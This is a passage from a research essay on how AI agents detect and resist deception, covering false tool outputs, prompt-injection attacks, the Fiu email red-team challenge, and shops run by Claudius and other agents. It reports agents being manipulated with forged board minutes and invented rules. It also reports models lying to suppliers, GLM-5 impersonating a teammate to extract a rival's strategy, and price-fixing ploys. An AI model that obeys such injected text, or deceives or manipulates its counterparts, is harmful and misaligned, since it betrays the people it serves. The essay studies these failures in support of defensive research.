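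The trial is weaker evidence against practice than it appears, because most employees hardly practiced. In a typical exercise, about 90% of them didn't click, so they received no lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24% of users finished the material. Among those who finished, interactive training was associated with a 19% lower likelihood of clicking on a later message, while people who completed more of the static pages did worse. Ho and colleagues caution that people who finish an interactive exercise may have been less likely to click anyway.

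Earlier laboratory studies mostly found that phishing training works. But they often tested people soon after the lesson, with a quiz or a set of emails to sort, so participants knew to look for phishing, unlike a hospital employee reading email to get work done. Ho and colleagues also cite research in which quiz scores returned to their original level within four or five months, and another study in which the benefit lasted only a month. In another experiment, training did no better than emails that warned of consequences for failing again, which suggests that employees mainly needed a reminder that phishing exists.

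### When a lesson carries over

The gap between the quiz and the inbox is a problem of transfer, which means using a skill in a different setting from the one where a person learned it. In the classic experiments on transfer, reported in *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumor with rays if any beam strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumor.

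Some students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads to it, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. Roughly 10% of students solved the medical problem without the story, and about 30% did after reading it. When the experimenters suggested that the story might help, about 75% succeeded. Many students evidently had the knowledge they needed but didn't notice that it applied.

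Gick and Holyoak followed this up in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983). Stating the principle behind the story, or adding a diagram of it, did little to help people who had read only one story. People who compared two stories often worked out the shared principle for themselves, and those who described it well were more likely to solve the tumor problem. The statement and the diagram did help when people had two stories.

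A clerk who has seen one forged invoice may learn only about invoices. Comparing it with a false refund claim could teach the clerk that in both cases the person asking for money supplied the only evidence that it was owed. That principle also applies to a fake charity or an invented debt, which look nothing like an invoice.

Surface similarity can mislead as well. Some of the signs of infection the neonatal nurses relied on were the opposite of those in adults, so experience with adult patients would sometimes have misled them. The risk is greater with fraud, because swindlers deliberately make their transactions look honest. Someone who asks which past case a fake invoice most resembles will usually think of a genuine one.

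Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, tried to bring order to a long dispute about how common transfer is. Their taxonomy separates what a person has learned from the context in which the person must use it. The learning may be a specific procedure or a general principle, for example, and a test may require people only to carry it out, or also to recognize that it applies and recall it unprompted. The context can differ in six ways:

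- knowledge domain, such as invoices or refunds
- physical setting
- time since the lesson
- purpose, such as an exercise or real work
- social setting, such as working alone or in a group
- modality, such as a written form or a conversation

Most of these apply, with small changes, to agents. An agent might practice on forged invoices in one simulated portal and later face a false refund claim in a live chat while working alongside other agents. That would change the domain, software, purpose, social setting and modality at once. Time matters less, since a model's weights don't change between uses, although later training can overwrite what it learned.

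The taxonomy also helps interpret test results. A prompt that warns an agent about possible fraud works like the hint in the tumor experiments, because the agent no longer has to recognize the problem itself. An agent that performs well with the warning may still fail without it.

### Three predictions for agents

Agents that rarely see fraud in training should miss more of it later. An experimenter could separate the effect of rarity from lack of practice by training two agents on the same number of fraudulent tasks and giving one of them many more honest tasks. If the human pattern holds, that agent will catch fewer frauds in an identical test. The two agents should perform equally well if only the number of frauds in training matters. An agent might also become less careful during a single long job, checking the 500th invoice less closely than the 5th because all the earlier ones were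 honest.

Varied practice should transfer better than repetitive practice. One agent could train on 1,000 episodes of invoice fraud, and another on 1,000 episodes spread over forged invoices, false refund claims and fake references. Both would then face, without warning, a kind of deception that neither had seen. The second agent should do better, and it should also benefit more than the first from being told the general principle during training.

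An agent should learn nothing useful from losses that don't affect its reward. Suppose two agents practice with the same lying vendors. One agent's reward falls when the goods don't arrive, while the other gets full reward as soon as it places the order. Only the first has a reason to become more careful. The second may even become more trusting, because every order to a swindler counts as a success, much as every case of typhoid counted as a success for the physician. This is the safest of the three predictions, since it nearly follows from how RL works. A designer who adds liars to an environment but keeps the old grader may therefore make the agent easier to deceive.

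### Where the comparison with people is weak

Models have read far more than any clerk, including many accounts of fraud. They may therefore already have the varied examples from which people derive general principles. If so, varied practice would help a large model less than it would help a person or a small model. But having read about a kind of fraud doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize it. Most students in the tumor experiments didn't use the relevant story without a hint, even though they had read it only minutes earlier.

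The causes of human failure may also be absent in models. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and traced most of the missed rare targets to lapses of attention. A model's mind doesn't wander in any obvious sense, and it can't skip training by closing a page after 10 seconds. If agents neglect fraud because it is rare, the more likely cause is that training rewarded them for skipping checks.

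An RL environment can also repeat an episode thousands of times, whereas a radiologist has to wait for the next patient with cancer. A designer who worries that deception is too rare can make half the vendors dishonest, in effect making permanent the bursts that helped human searchers. Those bursts also produced more false alarms, so the agent might start refusing honest vendors. Even thousands of repetitions of one swindle give the agent practice against only that swindle.

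The largest difference is that the designer of a simulation knows who lied and can tell the agent afterwards. The grader can immediately and accurately penalize the agent for believing a lie. Lack of such feedback is probably the main obstacle to people learning about deception on the job. But the simulated cues may still be unrealistic. If every simulated swindler demands payment within the hour, an agent can get a perfect score by refusing anyone in a hurry, and will then pay swindlers who don't rush it.

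## Can agents tell when a page, tool or message is false?

Agents often accept false information from the pages and tools they use, even when they could have checked it. The strongest models are much better at refusing orders that an attacker hides in the same material. Refusing such orders is a different skill, so success at it is weak evidence of how well an agent spots false information.

### Hidden instructions and false facts

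Suppose an agent is shopping for office chairs and opens a vendor's page. A dishonest vendor could add text telling the agent to ignore its budget and order immediately, which would be prompt injection. The vendor could also claim to have 400 chairs in stock when it has none. That claim contains no instructions, and stock information is what the agent opened the page to find.

The agent can reject the hidden instruction without knowing anything about chairs, because a vendor has no authority to change the budget. It can't reject the stock figure on the same grounds, because vendors normally report their own stock. To tell that the figure is false, the agent needs evidence from another source, such as other buyers' reviews. Training an agent to ignore instructions on web pages therefore won't necessarily make it better at doubting the claims on those pages.

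An agent that ignored every instruction it read would fail at ordinary tasks. For example, *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, points out that a page may legitimately tell the agent to enter a code from the user's inbox.

Attackers also use lies to make their instructions look legitimate. In an example from OpenAI, false information in an email leads an agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early models often obeyed plain commands on web pages because they had not encountered adversaries in training. As models improved, attackers adopted the methods of con artists. Filtering out such messages is much like trying to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams,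 is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The two skills may also depend on a common disposition. *TrustMI* (2026) identified a pattern in models' internal activity that corresponds to trust. In one example, weakening this pattern led Qwen3.5-27B to refuse an injected request for a money transfer, while strengthening it led the model to comply. The two skills would be linked if weakening the pattern also made a model question false facts. This remains a conjecture because the realistic tests in *TrustMI* covered harmful requests, injections and insider threats, not false facts.

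### When the tools lie

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on false information that contains no instructions. The attacker intercepts and rewrites what the agent's tools return, but can't change the agent's prompt or weights. The agent can look for inconsistencies, but it has no independent source to consult.

In one experiment, five models judged whether claims from a fact-checking dataset were true, using searches that each returned ten passages. The models were wrong 7.9% of the time when the results were clean, 40.2% when one passage was false, 55.8% when three were false and 57.9% when five were false. The last three figures exclude cases where the model declined to give a verdict.

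The false passages misled the models most often when written in the neutral style of a news agency (54.8% of the time), compared with 42.4% for a formal academic style and 36.9% for rumor. The models seem to have trusted passages less when they showed some signs of unreliability, but anyone writing false text can avoid those signs by using a neutral tone.

Zhan and colleagues also report that cautious wording, such as "results suggest", raised the rate at which models rejected true claims from 6.8% to 14.5%. This is weak evidence because the percentages imply only about 15 true claims per model, and the increase came entirely from two of the five models.

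In the other main experiment, agents reviewed the literature on a topic by searching a database of nearly 10,000 real papers and following their references. The attacker had added invented papers that cited one another in a circle. Most models followed these false citations in most runs, and those that did spent about 55% of their retrievals on invented papers.

These entry rates probably overstate how gullible the agents were, because a single visit to an invented paper counted as a failure, and opening relevant search results is a normal part of reviewing literature. Fewer than 1% of runs returned to the invented papers repeatedly. But in sample transcripts, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 cited the papers as authoritative sources.

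The results below include a later rerun on five newer models.

| Model | Wrong verdicts when half the passages were false | Runs that followed a false trail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% (rarely used the tools) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
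| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false claims and avoiding false trails are independent abilities, because the features of a run that predict one kind of failure barely predict the other. They trained a statistical model to predict failures in one experiment from features such as wording and the number of tool calls, then applied it to the other experiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other.

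Even so, the table suggests that a model's resistance to one kind of deception is somewhat related to its resistance to the other. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest wrong verdicts and, leaving aside Llama, followed the fewest false trails, while Qwen2.5 did worst on both. The newer models show a similar but weaker pattern. Zhan and colleagues state that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other, which doesn't fit these figures. With five models in each group, none of these patterns is firm.

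The results do support the weaker conclusion that doing well against one kind of deception doesn't guarantee doing well against the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the ten models at resisting false claims, but it followed a false trail in 58% of runs. The newer models were wrong about claims less often than the older ones, at 42.5% on average compared with 58.4%. They followed false trails about as often as the older models that used the tools, but wasted fewer steps on them.

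### When the truth is within reach

An agent with no other source can't do much about a convincing lie, but the agents in Shah and Ozgur's *Synthetic Web* (2026) could check what they read. Shah and Ozgur generated 15,476 articles about invented companies, events and studies, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. Truthful articles remained available, and the agent had up to 100 rounds of tool calls.

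With a false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 barely searched more, making 6.61 tool calls per question instead of 6.45, and the models stayed confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. There were few human participants, and they saw only one of the four invented worlds, but their scores show that the questions were answerable.

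Agents can also fail to use an ability they have. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents with documents that five models with web search had all judged to be misleading. Three of those models then ran the agents, which wrote long reports. When the agents' sources included one misleading document, an average of 54.7% of their reports endorsed its false conclusion, compared with none otherwise. The models could recognize the falsehood when asked about it, but they often didn't check for it while working on something else. Many students in the tumor experiments needed a hint for much the same reason.

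When the false document arrived before the research began, 40.5% of reports endorsed its conclusion, and when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report, 85.5% did. Doing research after the document arrived evidently gave the agent some chance to correct the error.

Yang and colleagues found similar deference in stronger models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated false search results about half the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without a search, they adopted the false answer 33 to 40% of the time. Some deference is reasonable, because facts change and a search may be more current than a model's memory. But in the wider test, several models deferred on a fact that can't have changed since their training. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading corrupted results.

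The source of a result also affected whether models accepted it. Six models adopted false arithmetic 40.2% of the time when it came from a code tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the model could run code, but the results suggest that a model that rejects false text in its prompt may still accept it from a tool. Yang and colleagues also found that, across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning about it.

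Agents do check information when they are given an obvious way to do so. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for an item's color code after showing it a record that might be wrong. In a preliminary run, the model had a tool for verifying the code, used it in all 144 conversations, and answered correctly every time. In a later run without the tool, it repeated the false code in 14 of 24 trials, although it could have abstained. Labeling the record as unchecked did not help, and the model made 15 errors in 24 trials. The task is artificial and the two runs were worded differently, but the results suggest that Claude was willing to check. An agent buying chairs has a harder task because it must first think of a check that could expose a dishonest vendor.

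Checking doesn't always help either. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) found that when a tool kept returning false data, agents analyzing data sometimes settled on the wrong answer even after a check. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading feedback can leave an agent worse off than if it had no tool feedback.

### When agents decide to verify

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, studied how agents spend effort on checking. In a text game played on a grid, agents had to collect three keys and leave through a door. An agent saw only the 25 squares around it, and up to a fifth of the squares could be shown incorrectly. It could use energy to widen its view for one step or to reveal hidden squares nearby. The game's conditions changed every 25 steps, and the prompt warned that observations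 might be "noisy or misleading".

The four stronger models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, won 34 to 50% of games on the smallest grid and 26 to 38% on the largest. Qwen3-235B won one game out of 150. The stronger models did most of their checking in the first few steps and then almost stopped, although the game kept changing. Some of this drop makes sense, since an agent has less to learn once it has explored its surroundings. But early checks can't reveal later changes, so an agent that checks this way could miss a supplier that fills the first orders properly and cheats on the tenth.

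More checking didn't clearly lead to more wins. GPT-5 mini checked more than the other models early on and needed the fewest steps in the games it won, but it never had the highest success rate. In separate games without the other difficulties, it used the revealing action more as the number of hidden squares rose, from never to an average of 2.6 times per game. It also won far more often at the highest level than at low ones. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that it probed systematically only when the uncertainty was obvious, but with just five games per setting, the evidence is tentative.

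The errors in this game are random, and a symbol usually marks hidden squares as unknown. An agent that checks when it sees this symbol could still miss a forgery without one. Even ordinary faults can mislead agents. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced faults into files, databases and other tools, and 6 to 26% of runs ended with a confident wrong answer. The agents typically accepted the bad data when they first saw it and built on it.

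*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) took tasks that agents had solved and changed one condition that the solution relied on. All seven models did worse, and a high score on the original tasks didn't reliably predict how well a model adapted. Describing the change in the instructions recovered a substantial part of the loss, but an agent facing a fraud wouldn't be given such a description.

### Six thousand emails and no leak

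In June 2026, the software developer Fernando Irarrázaval reported a much better result in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, which describes a public challenge to make his assistant, Fiu, reveal the contents of a file of secrets. Fiu used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model access to things such as email and files. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none of them obtained the secrets. Some posed as administrators, invented emergencies or claimed to be running an audit, and several wrote in languages other than English.

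None of the 6,000 emails succeeded, but they weren't independent attempts, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Counting each of the 2,000 people as one independent attempt of similar quality would put the success rate below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. Counting every email that way would lower the limit to about 0.05%. The result is still impressive for an agent with only a few lines of security instructions, but it applies only to attacks like these under the conditions of the challenge.

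Those conditions favored Fiu. It had one known file to protect, and its instructions told it never to reveal that file because of anything in an email. It also didn't reply by default, because replies cost too much. Most attackers therefore couldn't learn from its answers and adapt. Irarrázaval considers an attack with 20 exchanges more dangerous than 20 separate emails.

Fiu also had good reason to be suspicious, because attacks were common in its inbox, whereas most emails in an ordinary inbox are harmless. It initially read emails in batches, and when a batch began with obvious attacks, it became more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval later gave each email a fresh context. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. If attacks had been rare, Fiu might have missed more of them, as people do.

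False alarms had almost no consequences for Fiu, because it had no other work to do. When one person sent it a screenshot, it replied that congratulations on its Hacker News ranking could be "an attempt to build rapport" before a request for secrets. A sales agent that replied this way would soon annoy customers. The challenge didn't measure how well Fiu handled legitimate requests.

Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 to resist prompt injection, and Irarrázaval expects weaker models would do worse. He did not run the challenge with another model or without the warning, so the challenge can't separate the effect of the training from that of the warning. The OpenClaw software alone is unlikely to explain the result, since Fadilpašić (2026) reported the same month, in *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, that phishing had fooled another OpenClaw agent.

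### General skepticism or a practiced refusal?

Many of the emails to Fiu contained false claims as well as requests. But Fiu didn't have to work out which emergencies were real, because its instructions told it to keep the secret either way. An agent that pays invoices can't protect itself like this, because refusing every invoice would stop all fraud but make the agent useless. The challenge is therefore good evidence that a capable model can follow a simple prohibition under pressure, but poor evidence that it can tell true messages from false ones.

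Results for other Claude models also suggest that a model can resist injection without being generally skeptical. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than Fiu's, adopted 49% of the false search results in Yang and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and no attacker was asking Opus 4.8 for a secret. A better test would give the same agent the same pages, with a hidden instruction in some and a false fact in others, and would also measure how it handles pages with neither.

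Telling agents to be skeptical has so far either made them much worse at tasks with honest tools or done little to stop them from accepting false results. In a small trial of defenses, Zhan and colleagues prompted agents to scrutinize what their tools returned. False passages succeeded 14% of the time, down from 41%, but agents completed only 54% of tasks with honest tools, down from 83%. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. Accuracy with honest search results stayed at 94.2%, but the models still adopted 70.0% of the false ones, down from 75.4%.

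Whether the stricter prompt is worth using depends on how common and how harmful deception is. If 1 task in 20 involved false passages and Zhan and colleagues' figures held, the prompt would prevent about 14 deceptions per 1,000 tasks and cause about 276 failures on honest tasks. It would be worth using only if a deception did about 20 times as much harm as an ordinary failure. That could be true for an agent that handles large payments, but probably not for one that looks up opening hours.

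## How do agents fare against people and agents who want to exploit them?

Agents that run small businesses have lost money both to people who set out to exploit them and through mistakes that nobody provoked. In the best-documented case of deception, two agents treated a forged document as a fraud but then followed its instructions.

An agent running a business can lose money for different reasons. It may not notice a customer's lie. It may know what it should do but give in when the customer keeps arguing, which a false web page can't do. Or it may run the business so badly that it would fail even with honest customers. The difference matters for training, because practice at spotting lies does little for an agent that already spots them.

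### A shop with mischievous customers

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. The customers were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shop and also acted as its wholesaler without telling Claudius.

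The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply after one employee's joke request started a fashion for metal cubes, and Claudius bought a lot of them and priced them below cost without doing any research. This was mainly a lack of business skill, since honest customers would have bought cheap cubes too. Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

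The discounts look more like a failure of resolve. Customers talked Claudius into offering many discount codes and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why Anthropic employees got a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Poor memory may be part of the reason, since Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of this first trial. Claudius may have forgotten its decision rather than given in to pressure.

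Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. In those cases it followed an absolute prohibition, as the email assistant Fiu did. A discount is harder to refuse because shops sometimes have good reason to give one, so Claudius had to judge each request.

### Better at trading, still easy to fool

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also added fixed procedures and a manager agent called Seymour Cash. The business now had few weeks with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London. Claudius became much better at finding goods, setting profitable prices, and completing sales with customers who acted in good faith.

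Anthropic had not trained the model to be a shopkeeper or added new defenses against manipulation. Several things changed at once, so the trial can't show which change improved the trading. But it does show that an agent can become competent at ordinary business while remaining easy to exploit.

The clearest example began with a vote on what to name the manager agent. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee told Claudius, without evidence, that their entire part of the organization had voted for that name, and Claudius believed it. The same employee then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business, and the people supervising the project had to take control back from him.

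When Claudius accepted the votes, it failed to detect that they were suspect. It could have asked the supposed voters, or counted only the votes that people cast themselves. The shift from naming an agent to electing a person was a separate confusion that might have happened even in an honest vote.

Other mistakes in this phase involved little or no deception, so being better at detecting lies would not have prevented them. When an employee reported that people were taking goods without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves, though nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also nearly agreed to an onion contract that US law forbids.

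### The forged board minutes

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees were tiring of the game, so the company let outsiders try. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) recounts how the newspaper's journalists tested both versions of the shop over three weeks. Claudius started with $1,000.

The first version of Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7. While only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, it was strict and wrote that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then the newsroom opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Over more than 140 messages, one of them, Katherine Long, persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour giveaway of everything in stock. Another journalist cited an invented company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought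 a PlayStation and gave it away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

The invented rule worked because Claudius didn't check it. The PlayStation failure was different, because Claudius gave the right answer at first and later dropped it. Long's success also supports Irarrázaval's warning about long exchanges, since Long could see what each message achieved and adjust the next. But Fiu ran on a much newer model, so the length of the exchange can't be the only reason Claudius did worse.

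The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash in charge, and rejected price cuts and special requests until Long produced a forged document that gave the business's purpose as bringing "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom. She also supplied fake minutes of a meeting at which the board suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales.

Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and called them an attempted fraud. Seymour replied that Long must get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting on the record, and that Claudius should accept no orders until then. This was the right check, but after more discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything became free again. The Journal mentions no confirmation from any of the four colleagues.

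The agents had noticed the deception, named it and found a way to test it, but they did not hold out for the confirmation they had asked for. Qwen3-235B-Think failed in much the same way with the faulty calculation tool. More practice at recognizing forgeries would not have protected the shop unless it also taught the agents to wait for that confirmation.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up as messages accumulated, making it easier to lose track of its original goals. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It tested agents on a simulated vending business and found no clear correlation between their breakdowns and the point at which the context window filled. But those agents broke down by misreading delivery schedules or forgetting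 orders, and nobody was pressing them to change their minds, so a full context could still weaken an agent that faces 70 persistent customers. Anthropic also told the Journal that the model running Claudius had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude, so the test may overstate how easily those versions would give in.

### Is helpfulness to blame?

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training its models to be helpful. It thinks the agents made business decisions more like "a friend who just wants to be nice" than a hard-nosed trader. This agrees with Maloo's argument about what human raters reward.

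Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) supports the explanation with evidence from other offices. It covers seven real vending machines at AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and six language models. Andon Labs calls all its agents "very sycophantic", so the trait isn't limited to one model. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, or $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent called this an incredible investment. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, so he paid nothing, and Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000. During the same promotion, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The promised goods would have cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. After a customer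 asked whether this was sustainable, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and ended up canceling orders.

The agent had made these absurd offers itself, so neither buyer had to do more than accept, and neither had to lie. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether its plan was feasible often corrected its behavior. That suggests the agents knew enough to see the problem but gave more weight to pleasing the customer. However, this finding comes from daily operation, and Andon Labs did not compare agents that got reminders with agents that didn't.

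The agents also had plenty of warning, since people usually tried to fool them several times a day at each location. Fiu became more suspicious when attacks filled its inbox, but these agents kept accepting bad deals, perhaps because the tricks arrived mixed with genuine orders from customers they were supposed to serve.

Helpfulness explains the discounts better than it explains the vote, because an agent can be eager to please and still count votes correctly. Claudius may instead have lacked any habit of checking claims, as expected if its training never rewarded checking. The two explanations are hard to separate because neither company compared models trained with different amounts of helpfulness. They could be tested by having suppliers overcharge the agent. An agent that mainly tries to please its customers should still resist, while one with no habit of checking should fail with both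 suppliers and customers.

Some failures came from the software around the model, not the model's character. Andon Labs' software at first showed agents only the names of Slack users. When some people created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's, an agent had almost no way to tell the two users apart, and they convinced it to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to approve each purchase.

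Later results in Anthropic's office were apparently much better. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the agent there was doing so well that it became "a bit boring", and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and he gave no figures. Anthropic's employees had also largely stopped trying to trick Claudius, so the better results are weak evidence that it had become hard to trick.

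### Losing money without an opponent

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge of hiring, ordering and stock, while people prepared and served the food. Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Futurism, Mona started with a budget of $21,000 and soon spent more than $16,000 of it, while the café took in $5,700. The café eventually paid about $15,000 to suppliers alone and made $9,000 in sales.

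Most of the known waste was plain over-ordering. Mona bought thousands of rubber gloves, which Futurism attributes to earlier orders dropping out of the model's context window. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on two other purchases. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and, when the staff objected, suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

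Mona failed to keep track of what the café had and what it could use, and this would have caused these losses even if every supplier was honest. The café also had few customers. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, the cost of running the AI matched or exceeded the revenue, so even an agent that no one could cheat would have lost money there.

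Newer models also struggle to find customers. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money, with losses from $18 to $503, and made 12 sales in total. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Many sound businesses would lose money in their first 77 hours, so these results are weak evidence about the models' commercial skill. They are even weaker evidence about how the models handle exploitation, because businesses with so few customers give people little chance to cheat them.

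### A simulation with dishonest suppliers

Designers of a simulation can include as many dishonest suppliers as they want, while an agent running a real café meets one only by chance. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It pays $2 a day for the location, so it would run out of money after 250 days if it sold nothing. The simulation ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than 10 days in a row.

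The agent searches for suppliers, negotiates by email and places orders. Goods arrive at a storage site, and the agent moves them to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

Andon Labs added hostile suppliers to its simulation after its experience with real machines. Some quote unreasonable prices, and others bait and switch, attracting a buyer with one offer and then substituting a worse one. Honest suppliers also bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries may arrive late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand costly refunds. A purchasing agent can therefore fail in several ways that the chair-buying environment rules out.

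Scores have risen quickly. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Opus 5.5 made less than its predecessor, Opus 5. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's score, though this estimate doesn't come from people playing the simulation.

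The balance doesn't show how well an agent handles dishonest suppliers. An agent that loses $1,000 to a swindler but prices its drinks well could finish ahead of a careful agent that keeps running out of stock. Andon Labs reports that the best agents keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Leaving a supplier that overcharges protects an agent from exploitation, but it works just as well when the supplier is honest and merely expensive. All three of the September models also lied to suppliers, which makes the scores even harder to interpret.

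A more informative score would record how much each agent paid hostile suppliers and whether it ordered from them again after a bad order. The agents' written reasoning could then help explain why they failed. An agent that never questions a supplier who switches the goods has failed to detect the deception, while one that complains about the switch and orders from the same supplier again has probably failed to act on what it noticed, unless nobody else sells the product.

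### Rivals who pose as friends

Vending-Bench Arena adds opponents that can adapt. Several agents run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. They can email one another, trade and transfer money, but each is normally scored on its own balance. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AIs but not which model ran each machine, because the agents had human pseudonyms.

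GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games and averaged $10,530, while Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Each earned less than it had alone, by about 27% for GPT-6 Sol, 25% for Grok and 12% for Opus. Sharing customers would reduce sales even among honest rivals, and the agent with the most sales had the most to lose, so GPT-6 Sol's larger drop doesn't show that it was the most exploited. Four games are also too few to conclude much from the gap between Opus and Grok.

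Individual episodes are more informative than the balances. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price of $2.15 and then charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The rivals could have foreseen this without detecting any lie, just by noticing that whoever broke the agreement first would gain customers.

GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, exploited a rival's trust more directly by posing as a teammate of an agent running on Claude and getting it to reveal its strategy. The Claude agent's mistake was probably failing to recognize the impostor, since an agent that believes it is writing to a teammate has no reason to withhold information. Firmer resolve, better pricing or better stock control would not have helped.

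The agent might have struggled to recognize the impostor, because a real teammate could have sent much the same message. But it could have stayed safe without recognizing the impostor, by treating every unconfirmed message as if a rival had written it and sharing only what would do little harm if a rival knew it. That policy would sometimes slow cooperation with a real teammate, but it would keep the agent's exploitability low, as balanced betting did for Pluribus.

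## What do agents do when a rule is stated but not enforced?

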